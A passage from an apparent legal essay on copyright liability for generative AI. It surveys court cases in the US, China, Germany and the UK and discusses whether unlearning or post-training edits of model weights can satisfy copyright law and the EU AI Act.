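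The guardrails did not end the lawsuit. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* reports that in October 2025 Judge Lee rejected much of Anthropic's attempt to have the case dismissed. The following March, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers asked her to decide the main questions without a trial. They wanted her to rule that both the training and Claude's outputs infringed, and that fair use excused neither.

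Anthropic replied in April with its own motion. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company called the training transformative and said it had long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. It also argued that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs in evidence. If Lee accepts the argument about users, a developer might not be directly liable even for an output that gets past its controls. A copyright owner could still sue the developer for contributing to a user's infringement or profiting from it, but the publishers had dropped those claims the night before Anthropic filed its brief. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) reports that complications from dropping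 the claims contributed to a pause in the case that moved the hearing from July to October.

Anthropic had said that it had no particular need for the publishers' lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers replied in August that this admission defeats the fair use defence, because a company that did not need the lyrics had no good reason to copy them. Marvel could similarly argue that if an edited model works just as well without Spider-Man, the developer did not have to train it on pictures of him. The developer's best answer is probably that the pictures also taught the model about anatomy, movement and comic-book lighting, and that the edit preserved this knowledge, but the developer would then be conceding that some benefit of the copying survives.

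Lee heard the fair use arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule. According to EconoTimes, the publishers' lawyer told her that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, and argued that such lyrics could crowd the market. Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics threatened demand for the publishers' songs. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use.

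She was less patient at a later hearing. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. The categories matter because a guardrail against reciting lyrics does not stop Claude from mixing phrases from several songs or writing a new song in the same genre. Similarly, an edit aimed at Spider-Man may stop an image model from drawing the familiar figure but not from drawing a hero who combines his mask with another character's cape, and it is not meant to stop new superheroes.

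Lee has not yet ruled on fair use. She has dismissed the publishers' separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, but Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* notes that they may amend their complaint.

### The Ultraman rulings in China

A Chinese court has decided a case much closer to the Spider-Man example. Ultraman is a Japanese superhero with a silver and red body and large, glowing eyes. A company with Chinese rights to the character found that a website's image generator would draw him on request, and sued in the Guangzhou Internet Court. On 8 February 2024 the court held the website liable for infringing the rights of reproduction and adaptation. The company sought RMB 300,000, and Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* reports an award of RMB 10,000, or about $1,400.

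The website had introduced a keyword filter before the court ruled. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* explains that the judges found the filter inadequate because users could still generate Ultraman by slightly changing their keywords. They ordered the website to go further, so that ordinary prompts related to Ultraman would no longer produce pictures substantially similar to him.

That order is the most useful guide so far to a possible output standard for images. It covers related prompts as well as the character's name, and the test is whether the resulting pictures are substantially similar to the original. But it concerns ordinary use, so a user who tricks the model into drawing Ultraman would not necessarily put the website in breach. The incomplete Mario edit described earlier might fail this standard, though a better edit could pass.

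The court refused to order the website to remove Ultraman from the training data because the website had not trained the model, but had connected its service to another company's. The NYS Science & Technology Law Center reports this refusal. Mondaq's *Guangzhou court makes landmark decision on AIGC copyright infringement* lists removal from the training database among the steps providers should take, but the list is advice for the industry and does not show that the court ordered removal. The refusal also does not establish that a company that trained its own model would escape such an order.

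The judges asked whether the website had taken reasonable care, rather than treating every infringing picture as proof of carelessness. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's first case on AIGC output infringement* explains that they drew on China's 2023 interim rules for generative AI services. According to Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement*, the judges found that a provider has a duty to warn users about infringement, give rights holders a way to complain, and label generated content that might confuse the public. The court also wanted to avoid overburdening a young industry.

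Article 14 of China's 2023 rules requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the problem with measures such as "model optimization training", in the translation HFG quotes. Such training is a post-training edit, so Chinese regulators already treat changing the model as a proper response to an unlawful output, although the rule does not establish that the change alone is sufficient.

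Later in 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court decided a second Ultraman case. The platform let users create and share add-on models that generated recognisable variations on the character. The court accepted that the platform had not made or distributed the pictures itself, but held it liable for contributing to infringement because it had not taken reasonable care to prevent the infringement. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that a higher court in Hangzhou upheld the judgment. A developer that erased Ultraman from its main model could face the same problem, since users may be able to put him back with an add-on.

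Later rulings have also focused on whether the provider took care. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that a company was not liable for false information its chatbot had given a user. The court found that the company had met its duty by using measures common in the industry and warning users about errors, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The case was not about copyright, but Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, an overview of the Chinese decisions, finds the same fault-based approach in copyright disputes and observes that providers with robust controls have so far defended themselves successfully. This approach is more generous to developers than the output view in one respect, because a provider that took reasonable precautions can be excused for an infringing picture.

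### From filters and lyrics to an edited image model

Most of these disputes concerned filters. Alsup considered software around Claude, the publishers' agreement with Anthropic covers text inputs and outputs, and the Guangzhou court considered a list of blocked words. Only Meta's extra training in *Kadrey* changed a model's weights, and the court did not base its ruling on that difference.

If only outputs matter, an edit would be as good as a filter that blocks the same pictures. But a developer running its own service has little reason to prefer an edit, because a filter can compare the finished picture with Spider-Man, while an edit has to work before any picture exists. An edit's main advantage is that it stays with the weights when a developer publishes them. On this view, the case for edits is therefore strongest when the weights are published, but that is also when edits are hardest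 to rely on, because users are freest to train the character back in.

Infringement is also harder to check for in images than in text. Meta's expert could count how many words of a book Llama recited in sequence. An image model can infringe by drawing Spider-Man in a pose that appears in none of its training pictures, so searching for duplicates cannot establish that an edit has removed him. Someone has to judge substantial similarity across prompts that users have not yet written. The studios' complaint against Midjourney also contains many allegedly infringing pictures, whereas the plaintiffs in *Bartz* alleged no infringing outputs. An edit might move Midjourney closer to Anthropic's position in *Bartz* for future pictures, but not for those already in the complaint.

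Blocking every infringing output would not excuse how a developer obtained its training data. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup approved the training but refused to extend fair use to the millions of pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a central library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, although the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users any infringing passages. The Copyright Office also thought that knowingly training on pirated works should weigh against fair use, though it did not consider this decisive on its own. A developer that took its pictures of Spider-Man from pirated films would face the same objection however well it had edited the model.

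The output view also assumes that whatever the model retains is harmless as long as nobody can see it. Alsup could assume that Claude's models had memorised the authors' books because, on his reasoning, the filter meant that memorisation did not affect the outcome. Judges in Munich have instead treated song lyrics memorised in a model's weights as copies in their own right. On that approach, Marvel would have a claim even if the edited model never drew Spider-Man again.

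## The view that the model itself holds the copy

The reproduction right covers copies that nobody looks at. A company that presses 10,000 unlicensed DVDs of a Spider-Man film infringes by making them, even if it then locks them in a warehouse. If a model's weights contain a copy of one of Marvel's pictures, the same reasoning applies to an edited model that never shows the picture to anyone, because the developer still has the copy.

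The statutes define copying broadly enough to make this argument plausible. Article 2 of the EU's general copyright directive, which Szpunar quotes in the advisory opinion on Google's chatbot, lets authors prohibit reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The US statute defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. A DVD is a copy of a film under this definition because people can watch the film with a player. On this view, a model's weights hold a copy in the same way, and the program that generates pictures from them serves as the player.

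The computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024) that a model contains copies of the training works it has memorised. By their definition, a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work. Memorisation happens during training, and a user's prompt later only brings out the copy. A painting's title contains almost none of the information in the painting, so if typing the title produces a near-exact reproduction, the rest must have come from the model's weights. They do not suggest that a model is a copy of everything in its training data, and they leave open whether fair use might excuse the copies it does hold.

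### Song lyrics in OpenAI's models

The Munich Regional Court was the first court in Europe to adopt this view. On 11 November 2025 it ruled for GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers and had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German authors. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law Munich court sides with GEMA against OpenAI*, the court found two kinds of unauthorised copying, one when GPT-4 and GPT-4o memorised the lyrics and another when the chatbot reproduced them in its replies. Filtering the replies would have prevented only the second kind.

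The court described memorisation as training that takes the text itself into the parameters, as well as extracting information from it. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that a claimant can demonstrate this by showing that the model, given simple prompts with web search off, repeatedly returns the same or nearly the same words. The judges found it enough that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied", regardless of how memorisation works in detail.

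Several commentators think the court mistook a model's ability to reconstruct a work for a copy of that work. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, argues that the judges stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the text and data mining exception by treating the mere possibility of reconstruction as an infringement. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* says that ordinary copies exist while a developer collects and prepares the data, but that the saved model is a huge matrix of weights that nobody can "open". Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, asks whether a probabilistic, imperceptible encoding falls under the reproduction right at all.

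Nobody can read lyrics in a compressed file without the right software, so the complaint that nobody can read them in the weights is weak. The complaint about mere possibility is better, because a user can get almost any text out of a chatbot by typing it in and asking the chatbot to repeat it, which does not mean that the model already held the text. Whether an output shows that the model stored a copy therefore depends on how much of the work the prompt supplied. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* notes that the ruling's authority is limited because OpenAI has appealed.

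### Six songs in Suno's music generator

The same chamber of the Munich court had to examine prompts more closely in GEMA's next case, against the US company Suno. Suno's service turns written requests into songs. The case is also closer to image generation, because Suno's system contains both a diffusion model and a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. The court ruled on 31 July 2026, and Suno could still appeal when law firms reported the decision.

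The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's lyrics, title and a style such as "Latino Pop", but specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos", 124 times for "Big in Japan", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 12 for "Forever Young", 8 for "Rasputin" and 4 for "Mambo No. 5". For each song, they submitted the output that most plainly resembled the original.

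Suno replied that GEMA had provoked the resemblance with 338 prompts, and that the weights held only learned patterns. The judges disagreed, according to Conventus Law. Lyrics determine roughly where the stressed beats fall, but a composer can set the same words to a different tune, so the prompts had not supplied the melodies. Repeating a prompt does not push a model towards a particular result either, because the input, weights and probabilities stay the same. The judges also ruled out coincidence, so they concluded that the melodies could only have come from the model, and that one matching output per song was enough to prove it.

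A rough calculation suggests that GEMA gained very little by choosing the best of up to 176 attempts. If a generator picked every note at random from the seven notes of a scale, the chance that at least one of 176 attempts would open with a given ten-note phrase is at most 176/7¹⁰, or about one in 1.6 million. Real melodies are more predictable than random notes, so the true chance is higher, but a whole chorus has many more than ten notes. Inferring from the output that the model stored the melody looks sound if the melody is distinctive, but the inference would be much weaker for a conventional one. In images, a cape and a muscular build would prove little. But a prompt for a "superhero fight scene" does not mention black web lines on a red mask, so if they appear, the model supplied them.

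Suno also argued that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. Image developers can make the same point, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 has only about one parameter for every four or five of its training images. The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored six songs, and that research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data. That link is relevant to famous characters, which appear very often in image training data.

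The judges compared the weights with two file formats to explain how numbers spread across a model can amount to a copy. A progressive JPEG scatters the information about any one part of a picture through the file, and an MP3 permanently discards sound that listeners would hardly notice. Suno objected that a copy needs a stable state that someone can locate and retrieve repeatedly. The court thought that full access to the weights met this condition, and held that the reproduction right does not require repeatable retrieval anyway.

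The comparison with MP3 software is limited. MP3 software stores every song it receives and plays back the same recording each time, whereas a model retains only some of the works it was trained on, and its output varies between attempts. A claimant therefore has to prove storage for each work, as GEMA did.

In the OpenAI case, the Munich court described the lyrics as taken over completely. In the Suno case, it required only that at least part of a work's content be taken over into the weights, and it gave more weight to which part was taken than to how much. This looser test could help Marvel considerably. A new picture of Spider-Man in a pose no artist ever drew is not a near-exact copy of any training image, so it would not prove memorisation under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. Under the Munich court's test, Marvel could argue that the recognisable figure itself has been taken over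 into the weights. No court has yet applied the test to a character, and Marvel would have to identify the works in which the figure appears.

### Why the text and data mining exception failed

The Munich judges accepted that the exception can apply to AI training. It covers the copies a developer needs for analysis, such as converted files and backups. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* points to an earlier German case about images, in which the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which compiles datasets. Hamburg courts held that creating such a dataset may fall within the exception, and an appeal is pending before the Federal Court of Justice.

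However, the exception did not cover what remained in Suno's model. Analysis extracts patterns from works, and the court did not see how a permanent copy in the weights could serve any further analysis. It also reasoned that the exception gives authors no payment because analysis ordinarily does not affect their own exploitation of their works, and that this reason no longer applies once a model contains the work. The court then held more broadly that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

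The court's second, independent reason was that Suno lacked the lawful access that the exception requires. YouTube gave the public access to listen to the recordings but not to download them. Suno had taken them by circumventing YouTube's "rolling cipher", a system that conceals the address of each media file and keeps changing it.

A post-training edit could affect only the first reason. If developers could reliably remove memorised works from the weights before release, they could argue that technology does prevent memorisation and that the exception therefore covers the training. No edit would change how Suno obtained the recordings. Complying with the EU's AI Act did not help Suno either, because the judges treated compliance as separate from copyright. An image developer would likewise gain no defence by describing its Spider-Man edit in the copyright policy the Act requires.

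### What the order to stop storing the songs would require

LG München I ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs in Germany, wholly or partly, by storing them in the model as parameters or other data structures. The order also forbids Suno to copy the songs in the United States for training, to offer the German public a model containing them, and to reproduce and communicate altered versions as outputs. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. The court did not rule on whether a filter, an edit or retraining would satisfy the ban on storage, so any answer is an interpretation of the order's wording.

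A filter would almost certainly not satisfy the storage part of the order, because it leaves every parameter unchanged. The order deals with outputs in a separate part, so the storage part would be redundant if stopping the outputs were enough. GEMA made a similar argument at trial, saying that Suno's claimed safeguards addressed only the reproduction of songs in outputs and not their memorisation. Steering the model's internal activity has the same defect, because it also leaves the parameters unchanged. Either measure might still help with the part about offering the model, since the court found that Suno held the songs ready for users to call up with open-ended prompts.

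Editing the weights could satisfy the storage part of the order, but only if the edit removes the song. The order prohibits a result and leaves Suno to choose the method, so its wording does not require retraining. Making the song appear less often would not be enough. If an edit reduced the chance of a recognisable "Big in Japan" from one attempt in 100 to one in 10,000, a million requests for the song would still produce it about 100 times. On the court's reasoning, the song would still be in the weights, because repeatable retrieval is not a requirement.

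The hardest case is an edited model that never produces the song in any test. The court inferred storage from outputs, but a lack of outputs does not show that the song is gone. The edit may have broken the link between the title and the melody while leaving the melody in place. If a little further training on unrelated music brought the melody back, that would be strong evidence of residual memorisation, meaning memorised content that someone can still recover after an edit. Without such evidence, GEMA would struggle to enforce an injunction, because the party that wins one in Germany generally has to prove any breach. Suno could then avoid a fine without showing that the song had been removed.

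Some edits might breach the order, because many methods train a model further on examples of what it should forget. If Suno did this in the United States with recordings of the six songs, it would again be copying them to train a music model, which another part of the order forbids. A court might read the order less literally when the aim is to remove the songs, but Suno would be safer with a method that needs no recordings.

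Retraining without the songs is the safest course, but Suno would have to find and exclude covers as well as the original recordings. GEMA's claim concerns compositions, and a cover of "Daddy Cool" by an unknown band contains the same composition as the original. A developer retraining without Spider-Man would similarly have to find and exclude fan art.

Suno could also obey the storage part without changing its model. That part applies only in Germany, where Suno keeps copies of the model to serve German users quickly, so the company could move those copies abroad. The separate ban on offering the model to the German public would still apply, so Suno would probably have to block German users too. Even before any appeal ends, GEMA can enforce each of the four parts by putting up €150,000 as security.

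The order names versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's service. Conventus Law reports that the court left the question of whether the order covers newer versions to later enforcement proceedings. German courts generally extend an injunction to conduct that is the same in essence, so giving an edited model a new version number would not take it outside the order if the model still contained the songs.

### Stable Diffusion in the English High Court

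Joanna Smith decided Getty's case against Stability AI in London a week before the OpenAI ruling. Getty's claims about training and outputs were no longer part of the case, so it relied on a rule against importing and dealing in infringing copies. Under UK law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article because Stability AI had copied Getty's photographs during training.

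Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so the rule applies to downloadable weights. But she held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy, so weights that store none of Getty's photographs are not an infringing copy merely because their developer copied the photographs during development.

The English and German rulings conflict less than PPC Land, a trade news site, implies by calling them "two readings of the same technical question". Getty had not alleged storage, so Smith had no memorised image to consider. GEMA argued that Suno's weights contained six particular songs and submitted outputs to prove it. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) similarly suggests that the outcome of a case may depend heavily on the particular model, its training and how it generates outputs.

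Smith's wording could matter for edited models. She described Stable Diffusion as a model that does not store or reproduce the works "and has never done so". A model that once contained a memorised picture of Spider-Man would not fit that description, even if an edit removed the picture completely. But Smith was not thinking about edited models, and it would be odd if a copy that no longer exists made the weights unlawful for ever.

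Getty's appeal could be more important. Simmons & Simmons reported that the Court of Appeal would hear it on 10 November 2026, and *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, from Pinsent Masons, gave the same week. Getty's argument depends on how Stability AI made the weights, not on what they contain. If the appeal judges accept it, a developer could erase every trace of a photograph from a model and still be importing an infringing copy, because the edit would not change how the model was made. The developer would need a licence or a model trained without the photographs. If the judges uphold Smith's ruling, the contents of the weights will remain the issue, and an effective edit could help a developer facing evidence of memorisation.

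### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for Germany and the rest of the EU, but its first generative AI case may not be suitable for that. The Hungarian publisher Like Company complains that Google used its news articles in training the Gemini models and in the chatbot's answers. An Advocate General advises the judges before they rule, but his opinion does not bind them.

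Szpunar advised the court on 3 November 2026 not to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of them, the kind of use the press publishers' right covers. For completeness, he added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he would apply the exception only if developers have lawful access, which rules out pirate sites and circumventing technical protection, and respect machine-readable opt-outs.

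His opinion discusses the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. The press release reports no conclusion on whether the finished model is itself a copy, and he cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. His general approval of training does not answer the Munich court's objection. The court accepts that developers may analyse works but denies that they may keep those works in the weights.

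He was more definite about outputs, saying that a chatbot's provider is responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Editing the model might count as such a measure, but this part of the opinion concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering, so an image developer could rely on it only by analogy.

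The judges have begun deliberating, and KIberblick reported on 4 November that they had set no date for judgment. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, predicted that the court could probably avoid deciding whether a model is a copy, and Szpunar's advice gives it a straightforward way to do so. The Munich chamber chose not to refer the issue to the Court of Justice in Suno's case, so the next European guidance may come from the appeal in OpenAI's case.

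### The argument in US courts

In August 2024 William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed this argument to proceed against an image model without deciding whether it is right. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss a suit by the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists against Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures. They cited research in which people extracted training images from such models, and a remark by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

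Orrick held that the pictures might be in the model as mathematical representations, and that the change of medium did not defeat the claim at that stage. He made no finding about what Stable Diffusion contains, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the alleged facts are true. The chief executive's remark can't be literally correct, because it implies compression by a factor of 50,000, far more than any ordinary image format achieves without ruining the picture. As in Suno's case, the artists need evidence only that the model retains particular pictures of theirs, not the whole collection.

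If a court finds that a model's weights contain a copy of a picture, companies that never trained a model could also be liable. The artists can argue that every company copying or distributing the weights copies or distributes the picture too. This would make their case much stronger against companies such as DeviantArt, a defendant whose art website had offered an image generator based on Stable Diffusion.

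The US Copyright Office also accepts in principle that weights can be copies. The Munich judges applied US law to Suno's training. Conventus Law reports that they did not decide whether weights can be copies under that law, because the downloads, converted files and backups were reproductions in any case.

### Whether the rulings conflict

The German and English rulings differ mainly in their facts. UK law treats storing a work electronically in any medium as copying, so an English judge given evidence like GEMA's could find a copy in a model's weights. The Munich court acknowledged that "Not all models memorize their training data", in the translation that PPC Land quotes. If GEMA had argued its case as Getty did, without claiming that the weights contained any particular song, the Munich judges would have had no stored work to rule on.

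The Munich and English courts may still disagree about the law, apart from any difference in the facts. The Munich court considers it irrelevant how a model memorises a work, as long as the output is recognisably that work and the prompt did not supply it. Smith relied on an account of the weights as the product of learned patterns. Suppose a developer proved that its model assembles Spider-Man from general patterns it learned for masks, webs and the colours red and blue, without retaining any single picture. The Munich judges would probably still find that the weights embody him, while an English court might not. The appeals in both countries could narrow or widen this difference.

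The conflict between Germany and California is clearly one of law. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which involved no infringing outputs, Judge Alsup found the training to be fair use even though he assumed the model had memorised the works. The Munich court, applying US law to Suno's training, distinguished *Bartz* because Suno's outputs did reproduce the songs. Under German law, it treated the outputs as evidence that the songs were in the weights, and held that storing the songs there was a separate infringement. A developer might therefore satisfy a Californian court with an edit that stops a model from producing Spider-Man without removing him from the weights, and still infringe in Germany by keeping the edited weights on a server in Frankfurt.

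## The view that an edit is a reasonable precaution, not compliance

The judges in California and Munich both looked at results. In California the question was whether users had received infringing text, and in Munich it was whether the weights contained the songs. Bogen and colleagues doubt that editing a model can guarantee that it contains no protected work or never produces infringing output. Their paper, by more than thirty authors from computer science, law and policy, treats an edit as a precaution that may be worth taking but will not deliver full compliance. Judges and regulators would then have to decide how much precaution is enough and what should happen when infringing pictures appear anyway.

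Cooper and Grimmelmann, who helped write this paper, argue elsewhere that a model contains copies of the works it has memorised. The paper leaves that question aside and deals with training data and outputs.

### Five mismatches between unlearning and copyright

Bogen and colleagues use "unlearning" for both removal and suppression. They describe five mismatches between what these methods do and what people hope to achieve with them.

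Suppressing outputs is not a substitute for removing training data. If a court ordered a developer to remove a photographer's portrait from its training data, an edit that stops the model from reproducing the portrait would probably not satisfy the order, because the portrait has still influenced the weights. Filters have a similar problem, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him and was probably trained on pictures of him. Even if the developer removed Spider-Man from the image model completely, the filter would still contain information about him.

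Removing training data does not guarantee suppression either, and the developer has to decide what to remove. Leaving out the official images of Spider-Man may not be enough, because the model can generalise from the remaining data. A developer who left out everything to do with comic books, spiders, human figures and the colours red and blue might well succeed, but the model would then be useless for most other requests.

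A model also differs from its outputs, partly because the user contributes to each output. Someone who asks for a lean man in a red and blue suit, with black web lines and large white eyes, has described much of Spider-Man's appearance. A model retrained without images of Spider-Man may still be able to draw him from that prompt. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this "ununlearning", because the prompt reintroduces what the developer removed. Since a model differs from its outputs, a set of test images without the character also does not establish what the weights contain.

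Liability can also depend on how someone uses an image. Bogen and colleagues think that someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to be held liable for infringement. If the same person prints it on T-shirts and sells them, Disney has a much better claim. The picture is identical in both cases, so no change to the model could permit one use and prevent the other.

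Finally, unlearning can affect images it wasn't meant to affect. To stop a model from drawing cartoons that look too much like Mickey, a developer might have to make it forget other cartoon mice, even though they don't infringe copyright. An edit aimed at Spider-Man might make the model worse at drawing other heroes in red and blue.

These arguments come from first principles, not measurements. They are good reasons to reject any guarantee that an edited model will never infringe. But a judge cannot use them to estimate how often a particular edit fails, and a copyright holder such as Marvel would care a great deal whether it fails once in ten requests or once in a million.

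### How CommonCanvas drew Mickey Mouse

The paper's best evidence about copyright comes from CommonCanvas, a model trained only on images whose owners had permitted reuse in advance through Creative Commons licences. The training images included no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, but they did include personal photographs in which he appeared, such as visitors' photographs from Disney World. Bogen and colleagues print one of these photographs beside a picture that the model generated from the prompt "Mickey Mouse". The generated picture resembles him, and they think a court could find such pictures substantially similar to Disney's character.

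The licences did not prevent this because a photograph of Mickey involves two sets of rights. A visitor to Disney World can license her photograph but not Disney's rights in the character it shows. Checking the licence on every image therefore does not keep protected characters out of a collection.

Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas as a kind of "gold standard" model, the term researchers use for a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. The comparison is only partly fair, because the developers selected images by licence and had not set out to remove Mickey. A developer who searched for him by subject could also have excluded the holiday photographs, but would then have had to decide what to do about toys, birthday cakes and murals. CommonCanvas is good evidence that leaving out the official images is not enough, but it does not show whether a more thorough search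 would be. One generated picture also does not show how often the model produces a recognisable Mickey. In the United States, whether such a picture infringes would also depend on whether it includes features of Mickey that are still under copyright, which in 2026 means those added after 1930.

A developer accused of copying might retrain its model without the claimant's pictures, show that the new model still draws something similar, and argue that those pictures did not cause the resemblance. This argument could be valuable because independent creation is a defence to infringement. Bogen and colleagues call it tempting but incorrect, because other copies of the claimant's work, or works derived from it, may remain in the data, as in the example of the holiday photographs.

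Claimants would also find it hard to prove that their pictures are the reason a model can draw a character. Even if a model retrained without those pictures no longer draws the character, the change could be due to chance, because two models trained on identical data can respond to the same prompt with noticeably different pictures. A claimant would need to compare many pictures, and ideally several retrained models, to have strong evidence. Few could afford to, given the cost of training a large model.

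### Judging the effort instead of the result

Bogen and colleagues advise judges and policymakers to decide what would count as reasonable best efforts in each setting, and to expect imperfect results. In their example, a regulator expects a company to remove specific training data and suppress related outputs. If the company does so and the model still produces something similar, the regulator asks whether the company took reasonable steps to fix the problem, and it does not seek massive fines.

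This advice concerns only penalties, so the copyright owner may still be owed compensation for the pictures that got through. A court could accept that the developer of the edited Spider-Man model had behaved responsibly and still order it to pay Marvel for each infringing picture or to improve the edit.

Bogen and colleagues also predict that technical solutions are unlikely to improve significantly soon. This is the weakest part of their case because AI research moves quickly, but most of their argument does not depend on it. Even with a perfect editing method, a developer could not know whether a user would turn a picture into a parody or a T-shirt.

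European privacy law offers a precedent for accepting suppression instead of deletion. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what Google must do when someone has the right to have links removed from searches for their name. As Bogen and colleagues recount, the court did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. Google had to remove the links from the European versions of its search engine and, where necessary, take measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" European users from reaching them. The words "seriously discourage" allow for some failures. Bogen and colleagues expect a similar test of reasonable or proportionate effort for AI models, with evidence coming from testers who try to extract the suppressed information.

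Copyright law makes less use of such a test. In the United States, a company that directly infringes is liable even if it took care, although care can help it avoid the higher damages for wilful infringement. Precautions matter more in claims that the developer contributed to a user's infringement, in the terms of an injunction, and in the fair use analysis, where the Copyright Office gives effective guardrails some weight. Chinese courts have gone furthest, by first asking whether the provider was at fault. The same edit could therefore be a nearly complete defence in Hangzhou but only reduce the damages in New York.

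### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU AI Act includes a duty to make an effort to comply with copyright law. Article 53(1)(c), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to "put in place a policy to comply with Union law on copyright". In particular, the policy must provide for identifying and respecting opt-outs from text and data mining. A general-purpose model shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition may well cover a large image generator that draws whatever users ask for, but probably not a small one built to design logos.

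The duty mainly requires a provider to have a suitable policy and follow it. One infringing picture of Spider-Man would not by itself prove that the provider lacked an adequate policy. A provider that ignored Marvel's opt-out could breach the duty even if its model never draws him.

The Code of Practice explains in more detail what a policy should contain. Signing it is voluntary, and a provider may comply in some other way. Under Measure 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service, though a provider that releases a model under an open-source licence need only warn users in the documentation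 that such uses are prohibited.

The drafters changed their minds several times about what these safeguards should address. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a commentary by a group that campaigns for users' rights, traces the changes:

- The first draft proposed measures in the finished product to prevent outputs too similar to protected works. AI companies and civil society groups objected, and COMMUNIA argued that such measures would in effect require output filters.
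- The second draft kept the aim of preventing similar outputs but moved the measures into the model.
- The third draft replaced similarity with memorisation. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, signatories would have made "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model memorises works so thoroughly that it repeatedly produces infringing outputs.
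- The final version, released on 10 July 2025, dropped memorisation, which the chair of the drafting group had described as a technical term with no legal definition.

The last change makes a post-training edit more useful under the Code, because a suppression method that leaves Spider-Man somewhere in the weights can still be a technical safeguard against infringing outputs. But four months after the Code appeared, the Munich court treated memorisation as legally significant, which the drafters had avoided doing, so an edit that suits the Code may not help against a claim like GEMA's.

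Measure 1.4 applies whether the provider uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. Developers who publish a model's weights therefore have a particular reason to edit them, because an edit, unlike a filter, is included in the download.

It is uncertain how well an edit must work, because the Code sets no maximum failure rate and lists no prompts to test. Under the Code, measures should be proportionate to the provider's size, so regulators might accept an edit from a start-up that they would consider inadequate from Google. A developer that erased the name "Spider-Man" but never tested the prompt "superhero fight scene" would have trouble defending the safeguard as appropriate, particularly after a complaint. Signatories must also give rights holders a way to complain electronically and must act on well-supported complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

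Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, survey six areas, including copyright, where unlearning might help companies comply with the AI Act. They assume that unlearning a work does not cure the breach of an opt-out, because the breach happened when the developer trained on the work, but they ask EU lawmakers to clarify the point. They think unlearning could still help prevent further infringements in the model's outputs.

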